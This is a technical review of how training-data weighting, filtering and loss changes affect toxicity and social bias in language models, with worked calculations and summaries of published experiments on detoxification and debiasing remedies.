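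Raising and lowering the weight may not be equally effective. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that further training on selected text made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but they could still do so when prompted. One explanation it suggests is that toxic examples are more salient to a model and therefore harder to unlearn. If so, a developer could add toxicity with a high weight more easily than remove it with a low one, but the experiment didn't test this.

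SLUNG is strong evidence that the loss on toxic text affects how much toxic text a small model writes. A weight above 1 on such text is therefore fairly likely to increase toxicity, but SLUNG doesn't show by how much. It provides little evidence about social bias, since Wang and colleagues didn't compare how the models treated different groups.

### More hostile text

Adding hostile text to the training data is more like repeating hostile documents than weighting keywords. In an extreme case, *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) continued training BERT on 1.5 million messages from Reddit communities that the site had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They made 100 passes through the messages, with ordinary random masking.

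They then gave both models sentences with a blank, and report the three most probable words for "Women are ____":

| BERT | Probability | HateBERT | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *excluded* | 0.075 | *stupid* | 0.188 |
| *encouraged* | 0.032 | *dumb* | 0.128 |
| *included* | 0.027 | *idiots* | 0.075 |

Three insults together have a probability of 39%, although explicitly offensive words make up only 1.2% of the tokens in the messages. Insults are presumably much more common after "Women are" than in the messages as a whole, so this difference isn't necessarily a sign of amplification. Caselli and colleagues don't give the rate of insults after "Women are", which is needed for the comparison. If the model had learned the true probability of *stupid*, and a developer also put a weight of 5 on the word, the formula predicts that its probability would rise from 0.188 to 0.54.

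HateBERT is clear evidence that a model can learn to insult people from hostile text without any special weighting of the text. It is weaker evidence of bias against women, because HateBERT also consistently filled the blanks with abuse when Caselli and colleagues replaced *women* with *you*, *she*, *he* or *men*. Without the probabilities for *men*, we can't tell whether its output was worse for women. The size of the change is probably not typical, since few developers would train on such text 100 times.

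Ali and colleagues trained BERT models with between 11 million and 110 million parameters on Wikipedia, on web text, or on both in alternation, for 8,000 steps each. They had the models complete sentences about roughly 50 identity groups, took the 20 most likely words for each blank, and scored the completed sentences with a sentiment classifier. Negative sentiment was highest after training on web text alone, lowest after training on Wikipedia alone, and in between after training on both.

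The web models often filled the blanks with words like *stupid*, *sick* and *insane*, while the Wikipedia models were more likely to use *wrong*, *injured* or *wounded*. All the models completed the same sentences about the same groups, so a classifier's reaction to a group's name can't easily explain the difference between them.

Negative sentiment generally increased with the number of parameters. Models trained on web text showed higher bias during training, except for the smallest one. A keyword weight that appears safe in tests on a very small model could therefore have a different effect on a larger one, because the small model may lack the capacity to learn biased associations.

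Their measure of gender bias gave a different picture. For each of 28 occupations, they calculated

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{she})}{\pi(\text{she})} - \ln\frac{p(\text{he})}{\pi(\text{he})}$$

where $p$ is a pronoun's probability in a sentence that names the occupation, and $\pi$ is its probability in the same sentence with the occupation hidden. The division removes the model's general preference for one pronoun, so it would also remove most of the direct effect of a keyword weight on *she*. By this measure, stereotyping rose slightly with size in the Wikipedia models and seemed to fall in the web models.

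Differences between the texts partly explain the results. *Professor* was associated with masculine pronouns significantly more in Wikipedia than in the web text, while *nurse* was associated with feminine pronouns more in the web text. A developer who repeats encyclopedia articles to avoid abusive text could therefore strengthen a stereotype expressed in inoffensive language, such as the assumption that professors are men.

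The biases also changed when Ali and colleagues fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments, so a masked model's bias in filling blanks poorly predicts its bias as a classifier. Larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences as toxic, regardless of their pretraining text, but sentences with *gay*, *queer* and *homosexual* still caused unusually many false alarms. The likely cause is the fine-tuning data, in which these words probably appear disproportionately in toxic sentences.

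This study supports the claim that the tone of the training text affects what a model associates with identity groups. It can't show that toxic words alone cause the effect, because Wikipedia and web text also differ in subject, style and quality. Both experiments used masked models, so they don't show how much abusive text a chatbot would write.

### Less hostile text

Researchers can better isolate the effect of toxic text by removing it and comparing the result with that of removing harmless text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* used this method on a small masked model that takes about 30 hours of processor time to train, compared with more than 500 for the original BERT. The 100-million-word corpus contains speech to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles, and includes racist and sexual abuse. The researchers read 200 of the sentences their classifiers had flagged as toxic and found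 that the vast majority were.

The bias score was the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores. Better language models tend to score as more biased, and across nine small models similar to those in the experiment, the correlation between language ability and bias was 0.83. A drop in bias could therefore reflect lost ability, so the experiment included a control that removed harmless sentences. This hurt the model about as much as removing harmful ones but reduced bias less, so lost ability can't be the whole explanation for the drop in bias.

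The researchers also asked Llama 3.3, a much larger model, to rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. This improved the model's language slightly but reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have brought in Llama's own biases. Another possibility is that the rewritten sentences kept their stereotypes and lost only the abuse. Either way, toxicity and bias didn't fall together, so a developer can't assume that giving slurs a low weight will also remove stereotypes.

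In a separate experiment in the paper, the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of each sentence containing a gendered word. This enlarged the corpus by 59% and clearly reduced bias. As a control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences, which harmed language ability about as much as the swapped copies did but reduced bias only a little. Repeating text therefore doesn't necessarily increase bias, and the effect depends on which text is added.

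The comparison between toxic and harmless sentences is the best evidence here that toxic text contributes to social bias, as distinct from toxic output. But it used only one small model, and the researchers repeated only the gender-swapping experiment with different seeds. The bias tests may also not be sensitive enough. Zalkikar and Chandra (2024), in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, found that measures other than their own tend to underestimate the bias that masked models acquire when retrained on biased sentences about disadvantaged groups. A test of keyword weights that used only such measures could miss a real effect.

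Another way to limit what a model learns from toxic words is to replace words with nonsense. In *Synthetic Pre-Training Tasks for Neural Machine Translation*, He, Blackwood and colleagues (2022) pretrained translation models on 2 million pairs of German and English sentences. They replaced from 0% to 100% of the words with invented ones such as *wfnzc*, then fine-tuned the models on real sentence pairs. Even with 75% of the words replaced, translation quality stayed close to that of ordinary pretraining.

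He and colleagues counted a sentence as toxic if it contained a word from a list of profanities, insults and hate terms. In one set of German test sentences, 0.43% were toxic. After a model had ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on 20,000 pairs, 0.57% of its English translations were toxic, which they describe as amplification. With 75% of the words replaced, the rate was 0.37%, and with all of them replaced it was zero.

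That last figure may be low simply because a model trained on only 20,000 real sentence pairs has not learned many of the toxic words. After fine-tuning on a million pairs, the rate rose to 0.37% even for the model pretrained entirely on nonsense, so toxic vocabulary can evidently return through later training.

The amplification itself is doubtful. The rates change in steps of about 0.03 percentage points, which implies around 3,000 test sentences, so the increase from 0.43% to 0.57% is about four sentences. On a second test set, taken from the web, toxicity fell from 0.57% of source sentences to between 0.36% and 0.43% of translations from the ordinarily pretrained models. In any case, He and colleagues compare translations with their source text, not with the output of a model with equal weights.

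The experiment suggests that a model which sees fewer real words in pretraining may later produce fewer toxic ones. It helps little with choosing keywords, because the program replaced words at random, toxic or not. Replacing a word also hides it from the model completely, whereas giving it a low weight leaves it visible as context.

### When toxic text helps

Training on toxic text can also help a model detect abuse, which complicates the case against giving such text more weight. HateBERT detected abuse better than BERT after both had the same fine-tuning. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, HateBERT scored 0.765 and BERT 0.727 for abusive language, and 0.516 and 0.480 for hate speech. For offensive language in general, HateBERT's lead was only 0.006, which could be chance. When Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned the models on hate speech and tested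 them on abusive and offensive language, HateBERT did worse than BERT.

The strongest argument for keeping toxic text concerns what happens after pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a lightly moderated forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total, and they trained two models with different seeds at each level.

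Before any correction, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose from 0% to 20%, but they also got steadily better at recognizing toxicity. To see why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the models' internal activations. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none.

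They explain this with an experiment on a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns with only four internal numbers, so the patterns had to share space. If $v_i$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, that the model uses for pattern $i$, they define its overlap with the other patterns as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

An overlap near 1 means that changing one pattern also changes another. A pattern that was rare in the training data had a high overlap, and adding examples lowered it towards the other patterns' average of about 0.8. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text might not represent toxicity separately enough for a developer to suppress it without affecting something else.

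Li, Chen and colleagues tested this with several corrections: a prompt asking for respectful output; steering, which shifts some of the model's internal signals away from toxicity while it writes; fine-tuning on example answers; and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much each correction harmed the model.

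| Correction | Toxicity, clean text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

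The model with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic under every correction. Preference training gives the most convincing evidence, because it left the 4chan model with less than half the clean model's toxicity at almost the same loss. The results for strong steering overstate the advantage, because the same setting damaged the 4chan model more. At roughly equal loss, the 4chan model with medium steering had a toxicity of 14.3, slightly worse than the clean model's 13.3 with strong steering. On ToxiGen, a second set of prompts that targets minority groups, the same comparison favoured the 4chan model, with a toxicity of 8.2 against 19.8.

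Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the level of the steered clean model. With strong steering, automatically generated attack prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, but with only 200 prompts this difference could easily be chance.

Toxic text made the uncorrected models in these experiments more toxic, which is consistent with other evidence. But a raw model's toxicity was a poor predictor of its toxicity after correction, so a developer who plans to correct a keyword-weighted model should measure toxicity both before and after. Li, Chen and colleagues added new toxic text, however, which exposes a model to more varied abuse than a higher weight on existing slurs would.

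Better recognition of toxicity isn't a good reason to put extra weight on slurs either. The SLUNG models recognized toxic comments better than the model trained with ordinary loss, even though the zero-loss model was never trained to predict the sentences flagged as toxic. Seeing those sentences as context seems to have been enough for it to learn to recognize toxicity. No one has tested whether a model trained this way would be as easy to correct as the 4chan models.

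## Reducing amplification before and during training

A developer who expects keyword weights to amplify toxicity or bias can change the weights, the training text or the loss. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these remedies on a model trained with keyword weights above 1. Most of the evidence for them comes from ordinary training, so applying it to keyword weighting is an inference. The inference is safest for remedies that lower or reverse the loss on chosen text, because these are a kind of weighting.

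### Removing and capping weights

The easiest remedy is to take slurs and identity terms off the keyword list, so that their weight is 1. Rules such as TF-IDF compute weights without a list, so the program has to reset the weights of these terms to 1 afterward. Neither step fully restores ordinary training, because the remaining keywords still gain probability and every other word loses it. If the remaining keywords have a combined probability of 0.10 in some context and a weight of 5 each, the probability of a group's name with a weight of 1 falls from 0.010 to 0.0071.

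This fall is harmless for a slur, but for the name of a small group it adds to any underestimate the model already makes, and the model mentions the group less. Giving the name a weight of 1.4, the average weight in that context, would keep its probability at about 0.010. No single value works in every context, but the average weight over the training text is a reasonable start.

A cap on the weights limits amplification when the developer forgets to exclude a sensitive word. In the earlier TF-IDF example, a cap of 2 reduces the hostile passages' share of the total weight on a group's name from 40% to 20%. The odds of a hostile opening over an ordinary one grow by a factor of 2.2 instead of 6. The cap has to apply to the final weights, because dividing a capped raw weight by a low batch average could push it back above the cap.

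Caps also block useful weights. By the earlier calculation, the rarest names in a small training run might need a weight of about 29 to reach their true frequency. A cap could also weaken the protection against memorization that Li, Larson and Leach wanted, though nobody appears to have measured this.

### Lowering a weight only in abusive passages

A more precise remedy lowers a word's weight only where the passage is abusive. A word list can't do this alone, as a small example with the word *vermin* shows:

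| Sentence | On the word list? | Abusive? |
|---|---|---|
| Those people are vermin. | Yes | Yes |
| The mayor apologized for calling them vermin. | Yes | No, it reports abuse |
| The council cleared vermin from the cellar. | Yes | No |
| Those people should go back where they came from. | No | Yes |

The list treats the first three sentences alike and misses the fourth. A developer therefore needs a classifier that reads the whole passage.

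Suppose a slur has a probability of 0.30 after "you filthy", and 95% of those uses are in passages that the classifier labels abusive. After "police said he called her a", its probability is 0.10, and 20% of the uses are in passages labeled abusive. Under the weighting formula, giving the slur a weight of 0 only in those passages would reduce the first probability to 0.021 and the second to 0.082. The model could still report an insult, whereas a weight of 0 everywhere would remove the word from both contexts.

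The SLUNG experiment, which gave toxic sentences zero weight, is encouraging. The other close test is not. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. In one method, a sentence that the Detoxify classifier gave a toxicity score of $s$ had the weight

$$w = e^{-s/\beta}$$

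where $\beta$ sets the strength. With $\beta = 1$, a sentence with a score of 1 has a weight of 0.37, and with $\beta = 0.1$ its weight is almost zero. Korbak and colleagues tried different settings and kept the best, but the method reduced toxicity only slightly and made the model significantly worse in general.

The two results may differ because SLUNG gave zero weight even to possibly toxic sentences, while a smooth formula leaves them with much of their weight. Another possible reason is that SLUNG added a concentrated dose of toxic text, so it had more toxicity to prevent. Either way, a mild reduction in weight may not be enough.

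The choice of classifier matters too. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents one that labels sentences by whether they present a group positively, neutrally or negatively. It rates a sentence beginning "Not every white person is racist" as neutral, although a word list would flag it. But the paper's example of a negative sentence is a news report of an assault by three white men who made racist comments. The report shows the attackers in a bad light, but it isn't abuse. A developer who used this classifier to set weights would train the model less on reports of racism, so the classifier needs a separate category for reports.

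### Filtering documents

Filtering removes unwanted text from the training data before the program computes any weights. The simplest filter drops every document that contains a listed word, which repeats the *vermin* problem on a larger scale. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model to look for hateful views instead:

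1. Write short statements of the views to remove, such as a typical white supremacist claim.
2. Attach each statement to an excerpt from the start of every document.
3. Ask a model trained on unfiltered text how probable the statement is after that excerpt.
4. Remove the documents after which a statement is unusually probable, since they probably express similar views.

Eleven people then read samples of the documents. Among the tenth that the model scored highest, which the method would remove, 9.4% were harmful, 5.9% reported on or argued against harmful views, and 83.2% were harmless. Among the rest, 0.66% were harmful. Because the rest are nine times as numerous, at that rate they would contain nearly two-fifths of all the harmful documents.

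After a word list removed some of the data, the final filter used a stricter threshold and removed another 3.7%. Models trained on the remaining text had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered with the word list alone. On two standard language tests, they did better than the models trained on word-list-filtered text but worse than those trained on unfiltered text.

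Filtering can also raise the count-based weights of the slurs it misses, because it makes them rarer. If a filter cuts a slur from 10,000 occurrences to 2,500, the square-root rule of Zhang and colleagues doubles the weight of each remaining occurrence, so the slur's total weight falls by half instead of three-quarters. Computing the weights on the unfiltered text and keeping them fixed avoids this increase.

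### Filtering tokens

A document filter discards a lot of harmless text to remove a few bad sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens instead, to try to stop models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. It compared two methods. Loss masking leaves a medical token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it, which is the same as giving the token a keyword weight of 0 based on context. Removal also excludes the token from the loss, but replaces it with a placeholder so the model never sees it.

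At any given loss on medical text, models with 521 million parameters did better on biology after token filtering than after document filtering. This advantage grew with model size. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, ordinary training could reach the same medical loss as training with token filtering using about 1/7,000 of the computing power. It could match document filtering using about 1/30.

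Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because a word like *virus* can belong to medicine or to computing. It also marks whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", not just the obvious keyword. The same approach would suit insults made of ordinary words, which a table of token weights can't handle. The classifier adds only a small fraction to the cost of pretraining, but the developer first needs a labelled sample.

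Choosing between loss masking and removal is harder for toxicity than for medicine. Loss masking, as in SLUNG, keeps an insult in the model's input, so the model can use it to interpret the reply. Removal hides the insult, so a news report about it no longer makes sense. But removal is harder to undo. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text, those trained with removal needed roughly four times as much text as those trained with loss masking to catch up with an unfiltered model.

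One of Rathi and Radford's more encouraging results probably doesn't carry over to toxicity. After further training to refuse medical questions, the model trained with tokens removed from its data refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. They suggest that it only had to distinguish words it had learned from words it hadn't. That distinction doesn't work here, because most words in an insult also appear in harmless text. A model has to recognize how the words are used, and it may need examples of abuse to learn that.

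### Losing the ability to recognize abuse

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. Some selections left out documents that Perspective scored above a set toxicity threshold. Models trained with stricter filters generated less toxic text but were worse at recognizing toxicity after fine-tuning.

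Filters also affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with toxicity. The table compares average scores with those of a model trained on all the web text:

| Documents removed | Text left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |

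Longpre and colleagues note that the losses could come from having less text. That is a poor explanation for the milder filters, because removing the least toxic 8% of the text improved the score (last row). The model trained with this reverse filter was also the best at recognizing toxicity.

In the same study, filtering out low-quality documents improved most scores but made the models write more toxic text. One reason may be that books, which contain a lot of swearing and sex, score well on quality. A developer who repeats high-quality documents could therefore increase toxicity even without adding text from web forums.

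Replacing the toxic text that a filter removes might preserve a model's ability to recognize toxicity. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) replaced toxic samples of 2,000 tokens with the same number of non-toxic samples. The models became 2.5% better on average at detecting offensive text. Detection became 8% worse when the researchers removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, although these were only 2.5% of the documents. The second result comes from one pair of small models, and the two filters worked on different units of text, so replacement may not explain the whole difference.

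### Removing text about minorities

Filters don't remove text about all groups equally. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters on five samples of web text and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. They separated Western people from those they call postcolonial, a category that includes minorities in Western countries such as African Americans. The table shows five of the filters:

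| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma data set | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier based on web pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

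The list of sexual words removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men. The subject of the text partly explains this, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed. Perspective, with its high threshold of 0.8, removed mentions of both groups at nearly the same rate. The quality classifier removed far more mentions of men, but it was a poor safety filter because it kept 69% of the sentences that other filters flagged as harmful.

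Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at words for groups as well as named people. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people, and 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. The list of slurs flagged fewer of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%), because it lacks the relevant vocabulary. These rates don't show what share of all mentions a filter would remove, since the sample contains only sentences already flagged.

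Two students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One wrongly flagged sentence praised the African-American drag queen in a story. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so in general more than 11.5% of their flags are probably correct. Even so, a developer should read what a filter removes before trusting it.

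The harm to a group depends on which mentions of it the filter removes. Suppose a group's name occurs 1,000 times, including 100 times in hostile text. A filter that removes 60% of the hostile mentions and 20% of the rest leaves 40 hostile mentions and 720 non-hostile ones. The hostile share falls from 10% to about 5%, but the name also becomes 24% rarer. The hostile share can rise if most hostile mentions contain no listed word and many non-hostile ones do. Developers can check for both effects without training a model by counting hostile and non-hostile mentions before and after filtering.

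### Rewriting and rebalancing text

A developer can have another model rewrite an abusive sentence politely instead of deleting it. This keeps the sentence's information and leaves the training text about the same length, but it requires running a capable model over everything the filter flags. The main risk is that the rewrite keeps a stereotype in politer words, as may have happened in the BabyLM experiment.

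Rebalancing keeps the sentences as they are but changes how many of each kind the model sees. Udagawa and colleagues dropped negative sentences about each group until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about it. Their program first checked that a word referred to people, so "Asian visitors" counted but "Asian cuisine" didn't. The same check would help with keyword tables in which a weight on *black* applies to both clothes and people.

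In sentences about Arab people, the probability of *terrorist* fell to 46% of its original value and that of *assaults* to 26%. *Hospitality* became slightly more common. These figures describe only the text, because Udagawa and colleagues didn't train a model on it. The 1% limit is also severe. If 20% of the sentences about a group are negative, roughly the rate they found for white people, reaching 1% means dropping 96% of the negative sentences. That would include most reports of crimes and injustice in which members of the group were to blame.

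### Adding copies with the names swapped

For each sentence that refers to a group, counterfactual augmentation adds a copy that refers to another group instead. For example, if the data contains "She is a nurse", it adds "He is a nurse". Unlike filtering, this gives both groups the same contexts without removing any text.

Suppose an insult follows the first group's name in 40 of 1,000 mentions (4%) and the second group's name in 36 of 9,000 (0.4%). If the developer adds a copy of every sentence with the names swapped, each name occurs 10,000 times and the insult follows it 76 times, or 0.76%. If the developer then gives the insult a weight of 5, the model's best prediction is a 3.7% chance of the insult after either name. Without the copies, the same weight would produce predictions of 17% after the first name and 2% after the second.

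Swapping removes the difference between the groups, but the weight still makes the model ruder. The second group fares worse than before, with 3.7% instead of 2%. The developer also has to give both names the same weight. Otherwise the model will mention one group more often, even though the text treats them identically.

The BabyLM experiment is fairly good evidence that swapping reduces gender bias in ordinary training, though swapping also enlarges the corpus and reduces the model's language ability to some extent. Swapping is riskier for religion and nationality, because exchanging the groups in an account of persecution makes the account false, and many names and insults have no natural counterpart. A developer can limit the damage by swapping only in text that makes no factual claims about a group, but identifying that text requires another classifier.

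### Penalizing unwanted words

The remaining remedies change the loss. Unlikelihood training penalizes a model for giving probability to words it shouldn't use. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves, so their unwanted words were mostly words that had already appeared. With a list of slurs instead, and a keyword weight added, the loss at position $t$ is

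$$-w(x_t)\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \ln\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $C_t$ contains the unwanted words other than the correct one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The effect on a single unwanted word is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be its probability in the text, $q$ the model's prediction and $w$ its keyword weight, with a weight of 1 for all other words. The part of the average loss that depends on $q$ is

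$$-w\,p\ln q - (1+\alpha)(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

and it is smallest when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{w}{1+\alpha}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A penalty with $\alpha = 4$ therefore exactly cancels a weight of 5. In the long run, penalizing a word everywhere has the same effect as lowering its weight, so a developer who mistakenly weighted a slur should remove the weight. The penalty is more useful when it depends on the passage. It is also more useful when the model has to unlearn a word quickly, because it acts at every position, while a lower weight has an effect only where the word occurs.

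Korbak and colleagues tested a passage-based version that penalized every token in a sentence with a high toxicity score. Of the methods they tried, this one made the model by far the most resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic text. But the model also became very bad at predicting the last word of a passage, a standard test of understanding. Penalizing a whole sentence also penalizes harmless words such as *the*. SLUNG's reversed loss had a similar but smaller drawback.

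Welleck and colleagues' analysis suggests another reason. With $\alpha = 1$, once the model gives an unwanted word a probability above 0.5, the loss raises the scores of all other words, whether or not they make sense. A developer should therefore penalize only the offending words where possible, start with a small $\alpha$ and track the loss on harmless text.

### Equalizing predictions between groups

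A penalty on slurs does nothing about polite stereotypes. For those, a developer can add a term to the loss that grows when the model favours one group's words over another's. Garimella, Amarnath and colleagues (2021), in *He is very intelligent, she is very beautiful?*, continued training BERT with the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\ln\frac{P(a_i)}{P(b_i)}\right|$$

where each $(a_i, b_i)$ is a pair such as *she* and *he*, $k$ is the number of pairs and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The term is zero when the model considers both words in every pair equally likely. They used 65 pairs for gender and six for race, and each run took about five hours on one graphics processor.

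They then added a second term to break up groups of words that share a stereotype, such as *delicate*, *pink* and *nurse*. The table shows a bias score based on how closely the model's internal vectors associate each group with concepts such as career and family. A lower score means less bias. The original BERT scored 0.355 for gender and 0.236 for race.

| Text used | Gender, ordinary loss | Equalizing | Both terms | Race, ordinary loss | Equalizing | Both terms |
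|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.352 | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.490 | 0.368 | 0.314 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.473 | 0.173 | 0.422 | 0.206 | 0.132 | 0.284 |
| Brown corpus (mixed genres) | 0.373 | 0.255 | 0.172 | 0.396 | 0.222 | 0.274 |

The equalizing term reduced the score in all six cases compared with ordinary training on the same text. Adding the second term reduced it further in three cases and raised it in the other three. For race, the second term's word groups came from an axis between *slave* and *manager*, a crude stand-in for Black and white that could easily miss the stereotypes that matter. Garimella and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using the same kind of score, which may make the results look better than they would on an independent test.

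In the completed sentences, the original BERT described a Caucasian doctor as patient and helpful and a Black doctor as powerful and evil. After training with both terms, it described both as nervous, happy and upset. This removed the difference, partly by making the description of the Caucasian doctor worse. Some differences between groups are correct, but the term still penalizes a model for predicting *she* in a sentence about giving birth.

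A keyword weight can work against this remedy. A weight of 5 on *Muslim* and 1 on *Christian* shifts the logarithm of the ratio of their predicted probabilities by 1.61 in every context, and the equalizing term counteracts this shift. Giving paired words the same weight avoids the conflict. The term also compares only the probabilities of the groups' names, so in a next-token model it doesn't directly affect the probabilities of insults that follow them. To address those insults, the developer would need to compare the model's predictions after each name by running the model a second time on a copy of the text with the names swapped.

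### Labelling text by toxicity

The last remedy keeps toxic text in the training data but labels which text is toxic. Korbak and colleagues put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence, depending on its toxicity score, and started with the "good" marker when they generated text. Average toxicity was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained normally, and performance on language tests was about the same. Of the methods they compared, labeling gave the best combination of low toxicity and general ability, although filtering also worked well.

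Detoxify both assigned the labels and scored the results, so some of the improvement could reflect quirks of that classifier. Models trained with labels throughout produced clearly less toxic text than models given labels only in the last half or tenth of training. This is a drawback of adding keyword weights during continued pretraining, when most of the model's training is already over.

Prabhumoye and colleagues wrote their labels as plain sentences, such as a statement that the text is a non-toxic post. They labelled 90% of the samples with toxicity scores of at least 0.5 and 90% of those with scores below 0.1, which left about two-thirds of the data unlabelled. Across four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, asking for non-toxic text reduced by 61% the probability that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic. Filtering reduced it by 17%. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters,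 the reductions were 70% and 20%.

Most of the benefit depends on using the label, since the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller without it. Labels also do not remove the effect of a keyword weight. Suppose a slur has a probability of 0.0001 after the non-toxic label and 0.02 after the toxic one. A weight of 5 raises these to 0.0005 and 0.093. The slur is still rare after the non-toxic label, but the model uses it there five times as often as it would with equal weights.

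The labels should have a weight of 1. Otherwise, a rule like TF-IDF could give a high weight to a marker that appears before every sentence, because it occurs so often in each passage. The developer must also decide who controls the label. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that the toxic label makes the model produce toxic text on request, and anyone who can download the model can use that label.

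## Correcting a model that has already been trained

A developer who discovers amplification after training can often correct the model's output without retraining it. If the keyword weights were constant, the developer can do this with one subtraction per word. Other methods don't require knowing the weights, but several of them make models worse at handling minority dialects and text about minority groups.

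### Subtracting the logarithm of the weight

Since a fixed weight adds $\ln w(v)$ to a word's logit, the developer can subtract the same amount every time the model makes a prediction:

$$z'(v) = z(v) - \ln w(v)$$

In the earlier example, a weight of 5 raised a hostile word's probability after one group's name from 0.02 to 0.093. That probability corresponds to odds of 0.102, whose logarithm is −2.28. Subtracting $\ln 5 = 1.61$ gives −3.89, which corresponds to odds of 0.0204 and a probability of 0.02. After the second group's name, the same subtraction lowers the word's probability from 0.0099 back to 0.002.

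The subtraction has to come before temperature is applied, because a temperature below 1 also magnifies the weight's effect. At a temperature of 0.7, subtracting 1.61 afterward would leave the word's odds twice as high as they should be.

For a masked model, the developer subtracts the logarithm of each word's masking rate from that word's score. If the program masked keywords at a rate of 0.75 and other words at 0.15, this lowers the keywords' scores by 1.61 relative to the rest. The method can't repair models trained to predict only keywords, like those of Golchin and colleagues, because the other words have a masking rate of zero, and zero has no logarithm.

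The idea comes from research on classifiers. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) studied image collections in which some classes have far more examples than others. They subtract $\tau \ln \pi_y$ from the logit of each class $y$, where $\pi_y$ is the class's share of the training examples. They trace the version with $\tau = 1$ to work from around 2000 on stratified samples and two-class problems. They wanted to give rare classes a fair chance, whereas a developer correcting keyword weights wants to restore the original word frequencies, but both corrections remove a known factor from the odds.

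Menon and colleagues recommend tuning $\tau$ on held-out data, because neural networks are often poorly calibrated. They also explain why the correction should be subtracted. Some earlier methods divide each class's logit by a number that depends on the class's frequency, which has the opposite of the intended effect when the logit is negative. Dividing a slur's logit of −4 by 5 would give −0.8 and make the slur more likely.

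### Where the subtraction fails

Subtracting one fixed number from each word's logit can't undo a weight that varied by passage. In the earlier TF-IDF example, a group's name had a weight of 5.37 in hostile passages, 0.89 in ordinary ones and 1.34 on average. Subtracting $\ln 1.34$ everywhere would leave the odds of the name four times too high after hostile openings and a third too low after ordinary ones. Subtracting $\ln 5.37$ would correct the odds after hostile openings, but the model would mention the group about a sixth as often as it should in ordinary text. Repeating documents causes a similar problem, because it changes which words follow which.

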